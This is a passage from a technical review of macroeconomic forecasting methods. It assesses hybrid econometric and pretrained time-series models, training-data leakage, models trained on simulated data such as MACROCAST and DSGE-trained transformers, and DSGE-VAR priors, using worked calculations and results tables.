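eₛ = yₛ − ŷₛ, for every past month s = 1, …, t

êₜ₊ₕ = f(e₁, …, eₜ)

ŷₜ₊ₕ(hybrid) = ŷₜ₊ₕ(BVAR) + êₜ₊ₕ

The first equation computes the residuals, where ŷₛ is the BVAR's fitted value for month s. In the second, the pretrained model f extends the series of residuals h months into the future. The third adds the predicted residual for the target month to the BVAR's forecast for that month.

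Carriero and colleagues use two time-series foundation models for f, Salesforce's Moirai and Google's TimesFM. Moirai has 311 million weights and was trained on 27 billion observations, while TimesFM has 200 million weights and was trained on 100 billion. Both networks rescale a series and cut it into short segments called patches. TimesFM predicts each patch from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. The trained network can extend a series that was not in its training data without any change to its weights. Machine-learning researchers call this zero-shot forecasting. Carriero and colleagues write of training the network on the residuals, but the forecast they describe is zero-shot, with the residuals as input.

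Pretraining gets around the shortage of macroeconomic data, since a few hundred monthly residuals are not enough to estimate 200 million weights. When Carriero and colleagues fine-tuned the final layers of both networks on the US series, the forecasts were about as accurate as before or slightly better.

The residuals given to the network come from within the estimation sample, so the BVAR's coefficients were fitted to the same months. These residuals are therefore usually smaller than the true forecast errors the network has to predict.

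Shrinkage can also leave simple linear patterns in the residuals. Suppose a series follows yₜ = 0.8yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, and the prior pulls the estimated coefficient down to 0.6. Each residual is then 0.2yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, and consecutive residuals have a correlation of 0.26. Both a pretrained network and a one-lag autoregression can exploit this correlation. Carriero and colleagues attribute the hybrid's gains to nonlinear behaviour that the BVAR misses. But both of their hybrids use a neural network in the second stage, with no linear model there for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain comes from nonlinear behaviour.

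### Accuracy from 1985 to 2019

The table shows RMSFE ratios against a one-lag autoregression. The first number in each cell is the median ratio across the 120 series, and the second is the ratio for the worst series. The factor model, a second econometric benchmark, predicts each series from its own past and one factor common to the whole dataset. Chronos is a pretrained model from Amazon, and Moirai 2.0 and Chronos-2 are newer-generation models.

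| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.983 / 1.158 | 0.970 / 1.089 | 0.991 / 1.106 | 0.999 / 1.162 |
| Factor model | 0.965 / 1.103 | 0.980 / 1.183 | 0.992 / 1.105 | 0.999 / 1.125 |
| Moirai alone | 0.999 / 1.436 | 0.978 / 1.158 | 0.991 / 1.159 | 1.001 / 1.324 |
| BVAR + Moirai | 0.973 / 1.139 | 0.960 / 1.095 | 0.983 / 1.102 | 0.998 / 1.164 |
| TimesFM alone | 1.014 / 1.482 | 0.980 / 1.318 | 0.990 / 1.629 | 1.001 / 1.440 |
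| BVAR + TimesFM | 0.980 / 1.150 | 0.956 / 1.105 | 0.984 / 1.119 | 0.999 / 1.174 |
| Chronos alone | 0.961 / 1.086 | 0.966 / 1.068 | 0.980 / 1.097 | 0.993 / 1.083 |
| Moirai 2.0 alone | 0.968 / 1.068 | 0.961 / 1.063 | 0.978 / 1.117 | 0.995 / 1.189 |
| Chronos-2 alone | 0.945 / 1.101 | 0.937 / 1.035 | 0.967 / 1.077 | 0.979 / 1.102 |

At one month, the Moirai correction lowers the BVAR's median ratio from 0.983 to 0.973, and the TimesFM correction lowers it to 0.980. The gains are 1.0% and 1.4% at three months and close to zero at twelve. Carriero and colleagues test the statistical significance of the separate models' gains on 19 important series, but they report no such test for the hybrids.

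They put more weight on the worst cases. Moirai alone has a ratio of 1.436 on its worst series at one month, while the hybrid's worst ratio is 1.139. Most of that improvement comes from the BVAR, because the hybrid returns the BVAR's forecast unchanged when the predicted residual is zero. Manufacturing capacity utilisation, for example, moves slowly, and TimesFM forecasts such persistent series poorly one month ahead, with a ratio of 1.48 against the BVAR's 0.92. In the hybrid, the BVAR models the persistence, and TimesFM only has to forecast residuals that fluctuate around zero.

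The hybrids are not clearly safer than the BVAR. Their worst ratios are lower than the BVAR's at one month, but higher at three months (1.095 and 1.105 against 1.089) and twelve months (1.164 and 1.174 against 1.162). At six months, the worst ratio is higher than the BVAR's for the TimesFM hybrid and slightly lower for the Moirai hybrid. The hybrids improve more clearly on the series that the BVAR already predicted well. The best ratio at one month falls from 0.827 to 0.734 with Moirai and 0.720 with TimesFM.

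The hybrid also does worse than the pretrained models on some series that they forecast well. At twelve months, TimesFM alone has a ratio of 0.48 for housing starts, while the TimesFM hybrid's best ratio for any series is 0.677. Carriero and colleagues write that the econometric first stage lowers the pretrained models' errors for all series, but that can't be true of housing starts.

Their abstract describes the hybrid's forecasts as the "most robust and accurate", and the table doesn't support that either. At one month, the factor model and Chronos, both without any correction, have lower medians than either hybrid. Chronos alone also has the lower median at six and twelve months, and a lower worst ratio than both hybrids at every horizon. Chronos-2 has the lowest median at every horizon. Carriero and colleagues test the newer models only on their own, so it is unknown whether a BVAR would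 still improve the forecasts of a model as good as Chronos-2.

Chronos-2 does not outperform other models on every dataset. *Chronos-2* (2026) tests the model on the components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025. When the model forecast each component from its own past, it was about as accurate as automatically selected ARIMA and exponential-smoothing models.

Carriero and colleagues give no hybrid results for the period after 2020. They evaluate the separate models from January 2020 to December 2022, leaving out forecasts made between March and June 2020. All of them became less accurate and struggled to beat the autoregression. Moirai and Chronos did about as well as the BVAR and the factor model, which made some large errors in the second half of 2020. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation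 Models*, likewise found that pretrained models of New Zealand's GDP matched or beat classical ones overall but lost accuracy during rapid shocks. A correction based on such a model could therefore fail in the same months as the BVAR.

### Do the two models make different errors?

Carriero and colleagues attribute the hybrid's gain to the BVAR and the pretrained models having nearly uncorrelated errors at short horizons. As evidence, they report how the models' RMSFE ratios correlate across the 120 series. At one month, the BVAR's ratios have a correlation of 0.07 with TimesFM's, 0.33 with Moirai's and 0.52 with Chronos's. By six months, these correlations rise to 0.59, 0.76 and 0.84.

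A low correlation of this kind means the models do well on different series. At one month, for instance, the BVAR does better on interest and exchange rates, with a median ratio of 0.967 compared with 1.165 for TimesFM. TimesFM does better on housing, with 0.917 compared with 1.007 for the BVAR.

But a correction depends on how the errors move over time within one series, which the correlation across series doesn't measure. Suppose both models miss the same unforeseeable events, and each adds its own noise in amounts that vary from series to series. Their RMSFE ratios could then be uncorrelated even though their errors rise and fall together every month, and a correction would gain little.

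A more direct check starts from the squared error. If e is the BVAR's forecast error and c the correction, the squared error changes from e² to

(e − c)² = e² − 2ec + c²

The correction c lowers the mean squared error only if the average of ec, where e is the VAR's residual, is more than half the average of c². The corrections must have the right sign often enough to offset the noise they add. Both averages are easy to calculate from the forecasts.

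The size of the gains doesn't fit the explanation very well either. Carriero and colleagues write that the improvement is largest at one month, where the correlations are lowest. With TimesFM, however, the median falls by only 0.003 at one month, where the correlation is 0.07, and by 0.014 at three months, where it is 0.44. Moirai's ratios are more correlated with the BVAR's at one month than TimesFM's are, yet Moirai improves the BVAR more.

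### Adding a residual or passing it through the model

The gain may also fade because of how the hybrid applies its correction. The derivation below is from the hybrid's equations, and Carriero and colleagues do not discuss this point.

The residuals in the first equation are one-month errors. An error in the first month also affects the second, because the BVAR builds its two-month forecast on its one-month forecast. With a single series and one lag, the model is

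yₜ₊₁ = 0.8yₜ + eₜ₊₁

and substituting this into the equation for the following month gives

yₜ₊₂ = 0.64yₜ + 0.8eₜ₊₁ + eₜ₊₂

Without a correction, the forecaster sets both future residuals to zero and predicts 0.64yₜ. Suppose the pretrained model predicts residuals of 0.5 for the first month and 0.2 for the second. If the forecaster passes both through the autoregression, the two-month correction is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. The hybrid adds only the second month's residual, 0.2.

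The general formula for the propagated correction at h months is

0.8ʰ⁻¹êₜ₊₁ + 0.8ʰ⁻²êₜ₊₂ + … + êₜ₊ₕ

whereas addition keeps only the last term. If the predicted residuals are zero from the third month on, the added correction is zero from then on too. The propagated correction is still 0.48 in the third month and shrinks to 0.06 by the twelfth.

How much this matters depends on the persistence of the series. With a coefficient of zero, the two methods give the same forecast. Carriero and colleagues measure persistence by the partial autocorrelation at one lag, which has a median of 0.52 across the 120 series and exceeds 0.9 for 34 of them. In the one-lag example, the propagated two-month correction would be 0.46 with a coefficient of 0.52 and about 0.68 with a coefficient of 0.95. In a full BVAR, propagation would also spread a correction to other series. For example, propagating a predicted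 surprise in interest rates would also change the housing forecast, while adding it would change only the interest-rate forecast.

At twelve months, addition uses only the predicted residual for the twelfth month. A reasonable model's residuals are hard to predict that far ahead, so this prediction is probably close to zero, which would leave the hybrid forecast close to the BVAR's. The median ratios at that horizon, 0.998 and 0.999 against the BVAR's 0.999, are consistent with this.

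Propagation would make the corrected path consistent with the model's dynamics, as the Kalman filter does when a forecaster adds an outside forecast to a structural model's data. But it may not improve accuracy, because it also carries forward mistakes in the predicted residuals and relies on the BVAR's coefficients, which may have contributed to the original forecast errors. Running both versions on the same predicted residuals would show which is more accurate.

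### Training data from the test period

Moirai's training data include the Monash archive, a public collection of time series that contains a large part of the US dataset Carriero and colleagues use for their test. The sources listed for TimesFM do not include that archive, but they do include series such as internet searches and page views. TimesFM came out in 2024, so data from most of the test period were available for its training.

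*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) distinguishes direct leakage, where a test series was itself in the training data, from indirect leakage, where the training data contain closely related series from the same dates. The paper cites an experiment in which including such related series in a small transformer's training data changed its error by about 12% on average. The effect may differ in size for macroeconomic data, but the hybrid's median gain at one month is at most 1%, so even a much weaker effect could account for it.

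Pretrained models are often tested on data that was also used to pretrain them. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) documents a benchmark with three test datasets that developers had already used to pretrain TimesFM and two other models.

Twelve months ahead, TimesFM predicted the slump in housing starts that began around 2007 almost perfectly, while the BVAR detected it late and the factor model underestimated its depth. TimesFM may have picked up early signs of the slump in the series. But its training sample covers the recession, as Carriero and colleagues caution, so its weights may instead reflect what happened to many series in those years.

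To see how much hindsight can help, they gave the econometric models the same kind of advantage. They estimated the BVAR and the factor model on all data up to December 2022, then scored the forecasts for 1985 to 2019. Both models now beat the autoregression on most series and horizons and clearly beat Moirai and TimesFM.

The experiment shows that hindsight can reverse the ranking, but it doesn't measure how much hindsight helped the pretrained models. The BVAR fits its coefficients only to these 120 series. The whole dataset has about 92,000 monthly figures, equivalent to three or four of every million observations in Moirai's training data, so any one series has far less influence on Moirai's weights than on the BVAR's coefficients.

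The hybrid may suffer less from direct leakage than Moirai alone, because its input is a series of BVAR residuals, which were not in the training data in that form. But a cluster of large negative residuals in late 2008 could still resemble patterns from that period in the training data. Carriero and colleagues warn that the hybrid's improvement might come from information that a forecaster would not have had at the time.

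*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing a pretrained model only on periods after its training data end. This rules out contamination but takes a long time in macroeconomics, because a year of waiting adds only twelve observations to each monthly series and may well not include a recession.

### MACROCAST, a model without future data

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar build their own pretrained model, *MACROCAST*, whose training never includes later data. They pretrain it on about ten million artificial series with trends, waves, sudden steps, spikes and other shapes. This stage uses no real observations, so the network can't memorise any. The network has only one million weights, and pretraining takes 28 hours on a single graphics processor.

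To fine-tune the model on each data vintage, they generate 2,100 artificial datasets, each 400 months long. Some come from BVARs, factor models and autoregressions, and the others join randomly chosen blocks of the vintage's own data. Fine-tuning takes nine minutes, so forecasters can repeat it every month. A small amount of hindsight remains because the choice of transformation for each series, such as growth rates, comes from earlier work on revised data.

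The test covers 123 US series and the vintages from August 1999 to December 2024. It leaves out forecasts for the first half of 2020 and compares the rest with the figures available about six months after the target month. Horizon 0 is the month in which the forecaster makes the prediction. That month has no data yet, so horizon 0 corresponds to the one-month horizon in the test of the hybrid. The table gives median RMSFE ratios relative to a one-lag autoregression.

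| Model | 0 months | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| BVAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |

MACROCAST is slightly less accurate than Chronos-2 for the current month and equally or slightly more accurate afterwards. Its main strength is consistency across series. At one month it beats the autoregression on 86% of the series, compared with 53% for the BVAR. At twelve months the figures are about 75% and 17%. Its largest gain among the closely watched series is for payroll employment, with a ratio of 0.747 at one month, compared with 0.855 for the BVAR.

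The gains come mostly from recessions and periods of financial stress. MACROCAST predicted the federal funds rate, the interest rate that the US central bank steers, much better than the autoregression when the rate fell in 2008 and 2009, but much worse in 2022 and 2023, when the rate rose so steadily that a simple extrapolation was hard to improve on.

Leakage is again a concern for the housing series, where Chronos-2 has a median ratio of 0.762 at twelve months and MACROCAST has 0.921. Some of that gap may come from the wider range of patterns in Chronos-2's training data, and some from leakage. The comparison can't separate the two because the models also differ in size and design.

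These results show that a pretrained network can forecast better than a BVAR without using data from the future. However, they do not test residual correction, because MACROCAST replaces the BVAR and never uses its residuals.

### Correcting residuals without pretraining

Residual correction is older than pretrained models, and the earlier versions avoid the contamination problem that pretrained models have. In the early 2000s, forecasters were fitting small neural networks to the residuals of linear ARIMA models. The linear model was meant to capture most of the movement, and the network any remaining nonlinear pattern. But neural networks had a weak record on macroeconomic series, and *Boosting Non-linear Predictability of Macroeconomic Time Series* (Kauppi and Virtanen, 2021) used boosting instead.

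Boosting builds a flexible function in many small steps. At each step, Kauppi and Virtanen's algorithm fits a smooth curve relating the remaining error to each of the last twelve values of the series, and selects the curve that explains the error best. It then adds a tenth of that curve to the forecast. The algorithm uses the number of steps, up to 300, that predicts best on parts of the sample held back from the fit. Their two-stage version first fits an ordinary linear autoregression, then applies boosting to its residuals.

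If a forecaster estimates a separate linear model for each horizon, the twelve-month residual is already a twelve-month error. The forecaster can add the pretrained model's prediction of that residual directly to the twelve-month forecast, without passing it through the linear model's dynamics.

In Kauppi and Virtanen's simulations, with 500 observations each, fitting a linear model before boosting avoided most of the accuracy loss from boosting alone when the true process was linear, and gave up little of the gain when it was nonlinear. In the linear case, boosting alone had a mean squared error 1.9% higher than the linear model's at one step ahead, and the two-stage version's was only 0.2% higher. When the process changed its behaviour at a threshold, boosting alone lowered the error by 26% and the two-stage version by 25%.

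They then forecast 128 monthly US series from 1999 to 2016. The table shows the average share of variance each method explained out of sample, so higher is better.

| Method | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Boosting alone | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Linear + boosted residuals | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Linear + boosted residuals, without extrapolation | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

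An increase from 0.33 to 0.34 lowers the unexplained share from 0.67 to 0.66, which reduces root mean squared error by about 0.7%. This is similar to the improvement from adding the pretrained models to the BVAR at one month. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between series. The two-stage method beat the linear model at all twelve horizons for 14 series, while the linear model did so for none. The two-stage method won at ten or more horizons for 28 series, and the linear model for 10. For the other 90 series, neither method won at that many horizons.

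The correction did worst during the 2008 financial crisis. Some series took values they had almost never reached before, and extrapolating the fitted curves to those values produced forecasts that overshot. Kauppi and Virtanen therefore tried a version that skips the correction when it would require extrapolation, shown in the last row of the table. With this rule, the linear model remained the most accurate at ten or more horizons for only three series. They introduced the rule after seeing the failure and tested it on the same years, so it may work less well in the next crisis.

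Kauppi and Virtanen used revised data, but they trained each model only on earlier values of the series it predicted, which rules out the kind of leakage that affects Moirai. Their results are therefore the cleaner evidence that residuals contain a small predictable part. But their linear first stage uses only each series' own past, and some of the residual variation that boosting predicts might disappear if the first stage were a BVAR, which also uses the other series.

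## Training a transformer on data simulated from an economic model

Chib and colleagues train small transformers mainly on quarterly data simulated from a DSGE model, whereas the developers of pretrained models borrow data from other fields. In the August 2026 version of their paper, for all seven US series, the transformers predict the correct range for next quarter's figure at least as often as a vector autoregression, but the test covers only 31 quarters.

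### Simulating ten million quarters

The simulator is the Smets-Wouters model with two additions. Its shocks follow a Student-t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. The typical size of each shock also changes over time, so the simulated economies go through calm and turbulent periods. Without these additions, a collapse like that of spring 2020 would hardly ever appear in the training data.

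Chib and colleagues estimate this model on the 50 quarters from mid-1947 to the end of 1959. They keep the next 231 quarters, up to the third quarter of 2017, for training the transformers, and the last 31 for the test. The estimation sample is very small for such a model. Seven series over 50 quarters give 350 data points, from which the procedure has to estimate 450 unknowns: 50 parameters, 50 values that scale the shocks of individual quarters, and 350 volatilities. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the prior.

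The estimation produces a distribution of plausible parameter values. Chib and colleagues draw 10,000 sets of values from it and simulate 1,000 quarters with each, for a total of ten million quarters. The simulated economies differ in how sticky prices are and how long shocks last, but all 10,000 follow the same equations.

### Turning quarters into tokens

A language model predicts the next token from a fixed vocabulary, so Chib and colleagues convert each figure into one of ten tokens. They cut every series at its deciles, the values that divide the training data into ten equal groups, so an inflation token records only which tenth the figure belongs to.

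The lowest and highest bins have no outer limit. The fall in output in the second quarter of 2020 therefore enters the network as "lowest bin", like any bad quarter, and can't distort the next forecast the way extreme values distorted Pellegrino's ridge regression. But the forecast is a set of probabilities for ten ranges, so it can't distinguish high inflation from very high inflation within the top bin, and it yields no RMSFE ratio to compare with those of other hybrids.

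The deciles come from the real and simulated training data together. If Chib and colleagues pool the two without weights, the real quarters make up only 0.002% of the pool, so the simulated data almost entirely determine the bins. Most of the real figures may then fall into a few bins.

The model represents each token as a list of eight numbers, which it learns in training. Joining the lists for the seven series gives 56 numbers that describe a quarter. With ten bins per series, the model needs only 70 lists, whereas a vocabulary with one entry for every combination of tokens would need ten million. The network takes in the last four quarters, and its attention layers compute how much weight to give each quarter based on the values in all four. It then gives a probability for each of the ten bins of one series in the next quarter.

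Chib and colleagues train seven such networks, one for each series. Each has about 52,500 weights, and training takes minutes on an ordinary computer. TimesFM has almost 4,000 times as many weights. They write that during recessions the model attends to earlier crises, but its four-quarter window doesn't reach back that far, so anything it uses from those crises must already be in its weights.

### Mixing theory with data

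The networks train on both kinds of data at once, by minimising

loss = α × (average of −log p over real quarters) + (1 − α) × (average of −log p over simulated quarters)

where p is the probability that the network assigned to the bin that occurred, and α is the share of real data. In the main version α is 0.1, so a batch of 256 examples contains about 26 real and 230 simulated ones. Each real quarter comes up about 4,800 times as often as each simulated quarter.

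Suppose the training mixture gives the real data a weight of 0.1 and the simulations a weight of 0.9. Suppose also that after a certain run of four quarters, inflation moved into the top bin 60% of the time in the real data and 20% of the time in the simulations. If this run is equally common in both, the probability that minimises the loss is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 24%. If the run is ten times as common in the real data, the weight on the real data rises from 0.1 to 0.53, and this probability rises to 41%. The theory therefore has the most influence after runs that are common in the simulations relative to the real data.

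Chib and colleagues compare the simulated share to the strength of a Bayesian prior. At α = 0 the network trains only on data simulated from the theory, and at α = 1 only on the 231 real quarters, which it would probably overfit. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because an ordinary prior loses influence as data accumulate, whereas with a fixed α the simulations would still make up 90% of every batch after another century of real data.

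The more common procedure is to pretrain a network on the abundant simulated data and then fine-tune it on the scarce real data. Chib and colleagues reject this because they expect that 231 real quarters would barely change a network already trained on millions of simulated ones, and that the network would in effect memorise the DSGE model. They don't test this expectation, and the effect of fine-tuning also depends on the number and size of the training steps, which the researcher chooses.

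The rejected procedure has worked in finance. In *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on data simulated from a structural model of option prices, then fine-tuned it on real prices. The resulting network did much better than either the structural model or a network trained only on real data. The gains were especially large in small samples and when the structural model was not too far wrong.

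Economic theory can also constrain fine-tuning. In *Structural Fine-Tuning under Economic Restrictions*, Niu, Su and Yang (2026) adapted a credit-risk model to a changed market using data on only 1,000 borrowers, and allowed only predictions that satisfied seven economic restrictions. In their simulation, this lowered the root mean squared error by 28 to 39% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. They also show that wrong restrictions add bias. Both results come from outside macroeconomic forecasting, but together they justify running the comparison that Chib and colleagues skipped.

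### Results on 31 quarters

The benchmark is a VAR with four lags, which Chib and colleagues re-estimate on a moving window throughout the test. They report how often each model's most probable bin was correct and the average log probability the model assigned to the correct bin. The table converts the first measure into counts out of 31.

| Series | Correct: VAR | Correct: 10% real data | Correct: 90% real data | Log likelihood: VAR | Log likelihood: 10% real data | Log likelihood: 90% real data |
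|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 2 | 4 | 4 | −3.398 | −2.283 | −2.328 |
| Consumption growth | 5 | 6 | 6 | −2.933 | −2.251 | −2.301 |
| Investment growth | 5 | 5 | 5 | −3.051 | −2.150 | −2.184 |
| Wage growth | 4 | 4 | 2 | −2.103 | −2.325 | −2.333 |
| Hours worked | 25 | 25 | 24 | −0.461 | −0.696 | −0.559 |
| Inflation | 6 | 6 | 5 | −3.707 | −2.010 | −2.214 |
| Interest rate | 15 | 22 | 18 | −1.588 | −0.869 | −1.195 |
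| Random guessing | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | −2.303 | −2.303 | −2.303 |

With 10% real data, the transformers are right 72 times out of 217 and the VAR 62 times. Seven of the ten additional correct forecasts are for the interest rate. For output growth, the transformer is right in four quarters and the VAR in two, but random guessing would get at least four right 38% of the time.

Even the interest-rate result, 22 against 15, is hard to judge without knowing which quarters each model got right. If the transformer was right in all of the VAR's 15 quarters and in seven more, two equally good models would produce a gap this large in either direction only about 2% of the time. If the two models were right in as few of the same quarters as possible, the probability would be 23%. Both calculations assume that the quarters are independent, but they are not, because the interest rate stayed near zero for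 much of 2020 and 2021.

The transformers have higher log likelihoods than the VAR for five of the seven series, but mostly because the VAR did so badly. It scored below random guessing for output, consumption, investment and inflation. The transformers scored only slightly above guessing for output, consumption and investment. For output growth, their score corresponds to a typical probability of 10.2% on the right bin, against 10% for a guess. They have a clear advantage only for the interest rate and, to a lesser degree, inflation. For the interest rate, their typical probability was 42%, against the VAR's 20%. For wage growth, the transformers did worse than guessing, while the VAR did better.

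A few badly forecast quarters can make an average score as low as the VAR's. If a model gives the correct bin a probability of one in 10,000 in one quarter, its average score over 31 quarters falls by 0.3. The pandemic probably caused several such misses, since a VAR is as vulnerable to extreme inputs as Pellegrino's ridge regression. A VAR fitted to the same bins, or one with shrinkage, might have avoided some of them.

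Chib and colleagues don't compare the transformers with a Bayesian VAR or with a forecast that next quarter's bin will be the same as this quarter's. The no-change forecast could be hard to beat for hours worked, for which both models are right 25 times. They also leave out the DSGE model's own forecasts, so we can't tell from the test whether the transformer improves on its simulator. They use a single revised dataset, not vintages.

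When real data make up 90% of the batch, total hits fall from 72 to 64, barely above the VAR's 62. The log likelihood worsens for six of the seven series. For output growth, both models are now worse than random guessing, with log likelihoods of −2.328 and −3.398. Chib and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting on the short historical sample.

The exception is hours worked, whose log likelihood improves from −0.696 to −0.559 when most of the simulated data are removed. However, the number of hits falls by one, and the VAR still does better. Chib and colleagues suggest that the DSGE model may describe hours badly, so that a transformer less dependent on it forecasts them better.

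With twenty narrower bins instead of ten, the transformers' lead shrinks to 49 hits against 45. A network with four layers instead of two again gets 72 hits, but hits for inflation rise from six to nine and those for hours worked fall from 25 to 22. Shifts this large after a design change are a reason not to read much into any single row. Chib and colleagues don't report how much the results vary when the same network is retrained from a different random start.

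### How much theory a vector autoregression needs

Econometricians were combining DSGE simulations with real data long before transformers. Del Negro and Schorfheide (2003), in *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs*, use a small DSGE model as the prior for a VAR of US output growth, inflation and the interest rate. Loosely, they add λ artificial observations to the sample for every real one and estimate the VAR on both. This combination is known as a DSGE-VAR.

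In a one-variable version, suppose the DSGE model implies that inflation keeps 0.5 of its deviation from average each quarter, while the data suggest 0.9. If real and artificial inflation vary by the same amount, the combined estimate is

(λ × 0.5 + 0.9) / (λ + 1)

which gives 0.75 for λ = 0.6. At λ = 0 the formula returns the estimate from the data, and as λ grows it approaches the theory.

Fitting a linear VAR requires only the averages and covariances of the artificial data. Del Negro and Schorfheide compute these directly from the DSGE model, so they don't have to simulate anything and the prior contains no random noise. A transformer has to be trained on simulated data, because it can fit patterns that averages and covariances don't capture.

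Del Negro and Schorfheide made forecasts at 90 quarterly dates from 1975 to 1997, estimating the VAR on 80 quarters of data each time. Accuracy rose with λ and then fell. For the three series together, accuracy was roughly level for λ between 0.5 and 5, and fell sharply as λ approached infinity, where only the theory's version of the VAR remains. They also chose λ before each forecast by how well the whole model fitted the data then available. The chosen value was usually near 0.6, or 48 artificial quarters for 80 real ones.

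With λ chosen in this way, the DSGE-VAR clearly beat a VAR without a prior. A VAR with the Minnesota prior, which uses no economic theory and shrinks each series towards a random walk, was harder to beat. Against it, the DSGE-VAR's gains for output growth and inflation were only 1 to 1.5% at short horizons, though larger beyond two years. Its interest-rate forecasts were slightly worse at most horizons.

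On the same scale, Chib and colleagues' batches with 90% simulated data correspond to λ = 9, and those with 10% to λ = 0.11. Both values are outside the range from 0.5 to 5 that worked best for the VAR, and Chib and colleagues report no results for values in between. A λ of 0.6 would mean about 62% real data. A network with 52,500 weights may well need a larger share of simulated data than a VAR with 13 coefficients per equation, but only testing intermediate shares can show how much larger.

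Such a test would also help diagnose the simulator. *On the Fit of New-Keynesian Models* (Del Negro, Schorfheide and colleagues, 2006) measures how wrong a DSGE model is by loosening its restrictions step by step and recording how the fit changes. Trying several values of α for each series would do the same for the transformer, and could confirm or refute the suspicion about hours worked.

### Errors inherited from the simulator

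The main risk, that the network learns the simulator's mistakes, doesn't shrink with more simulated data, because every path contains the same ones.

*Merging structural and reduced-form models for forecasting* (Martínez-Martín, Morris and colleagues, 2019) reports that a Smets-Wouters model of Spain, estimated on a sample that included the financial crisis, put trend growth at 0.23% a quarter, although the average in the data was about 0.40%. A transformer trained on 10,000 paths simulated from that model would learn from all of them that the economy normally grows by 0.9% a year instead of 1.6%. Combining the same DSGE model with a VAR raised the trend estimate to 0.36% a quarter, because real observations could correct the theory.

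The estimates can be poor even when the theory is right. McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, simulated data from the Smets-Wouters model and re-estimated the model on that data, starting each search from the true parameter values. With 25 to 275 years of data, many parameters were estimated well, but the estimates of others converged to wrong values or hardly improved. The estimated elasticity of labour supply was about 93% too low. Forecasts stopped improving after about a century of data and remained slightly less accurate than forecasts using the true parameters would have been. Chib and colleagues use a sample of 50 quarters, half as long as the shortest one in this experiment.

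McDonald and Shalizi then fitted the model to US data with the series in the wrong places, for example with hours worked entered as inflation. They tried all 5,039 wrong orders. By one measure of forecast error, 38% of them predicted better than the correct order, and by another, 51% did. The correct order fit the estimation sample best once the priors were taken into account. Still, the forecast results suggest that the relationships the theory imposes between particular series contribute little to the model's forecasts.

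A transformer can forecast well even if the economic model's parameters are inaccurate, as long as the simulated paths move like real ones. Chib and colleagues write that the simulations supply economic structure and do more than enlarge the sample. Another possible explanation is that the network mainly learns how persistent each series is, which it could learn as well from a simulator without any economic theory. *MACROCAST*, for example, forecasts accurately after fine-tuning on data from BVARs and other statistical models. Training Chib and colleagues' transformers on data simulated from a BVAR would distinguish between the two explanations.

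Statisticians who train networks to estimate a simulator's parameters call the mismatch between simulated and real data a simulation gap. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the estimates gradually get worse as the gap widens. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for such networks, the output can drift from the correct Bayesian answer and instead reflect the training data and the network's design. The package therefore checks whether the real data look typical of the simulated data. Chib and colleagues could run a similar check on their four-quarter histories to identify the dates when the network is forecasting from conditions its simulator rarely produced.

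The 10% of real data offers some protection, and so does drawing many parameter values. Chib and colleagues also suggest simulating from several DSGE models, so that the network doesn't depend on a single theory. This would help only to the extent that the models' errors differ, and many DSGE models are variations on the Smets and Wouters model.

### Passing on the shocks instead

A forecaster can avoid simulation by giving the second model the DSGE model's estimates of what has been driving the economy. Martínez-Martín and colleagues tested this alongside a DSGE-VAR. They estimated their models of Spain on moving windows of 95 quarters and forecast up to twelve quarters ahead from 44 starting dates between 2005 and 2016.

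In each window, Martínez-Martín and colleagues extracted the DSGE model's smoothed shocks, such as shifts in labour supply, household preferences and price markups, and added them as extra series to a VAR and a BVAR. Adding several shocks at once greatly increased the VAR's forecast errors, because each new series adds coefficients to every equation. The BVAR avoided this problem, but its forecasts barely improved. The team therefore kept only the labour-supply shock, which gave the lowest forecast errors. Even with this favourable selection, the forecasts were almost the same as without the shock, except for the VAR's forecasts of consumption.

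A likely reason is that the shocks contain little new information. The DSGE model calculates them from the same seven series that the VAR already includes, and both models are linear. Pellegrino's trees gained from an estimated cycle, but they had no other macroeconomic data and could respond to the cycle in nonlinear ways. The Spanish result therefore doesn't rule out gains from giving DSGE shocks to a flexible model.

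The DSGE-VAR was the most accurate model on average across series and horizons, and the data favoured λ = 0.75 in all but one of the windows, even as the crisis entered the sample. The BVAR and a simple autoregression were significantly more accurate for GDP one quarter ahead, but the DSGE-VAR significantly outperformed the BVAR for inflation two to eight quarters ahead. The journal version by Martinez-Martin, Morris and colleagues (2024) reaches the same conclusions about the prior and the added shocks, and finds that combining models can also improve the predicted range of outcomes when the sample includes crises.

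### No return to the DSGE model

*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) connects the two kinds of model more closely by placing a language model with 1.5 billion weights inside six simulators, including Smets-Wouters. At each turn, the language model reads the state of the simulated economy and chooses a policy action, such as a change in the interest rate. The simulator then computes the next quarter and a reward based on how close inflation and output are to their targets.

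The language model makes no forecasts, despite the paper's title. The simulator projects the economy eight quarters ahead to score the chosen action. In the October 2026 version, the tables that should compare the training methods still contain placeholders, and the paper does not test forecast accuracy on real data. It therefore provides no evidence yet on whether a DSGE simulator helps a language model forecast.

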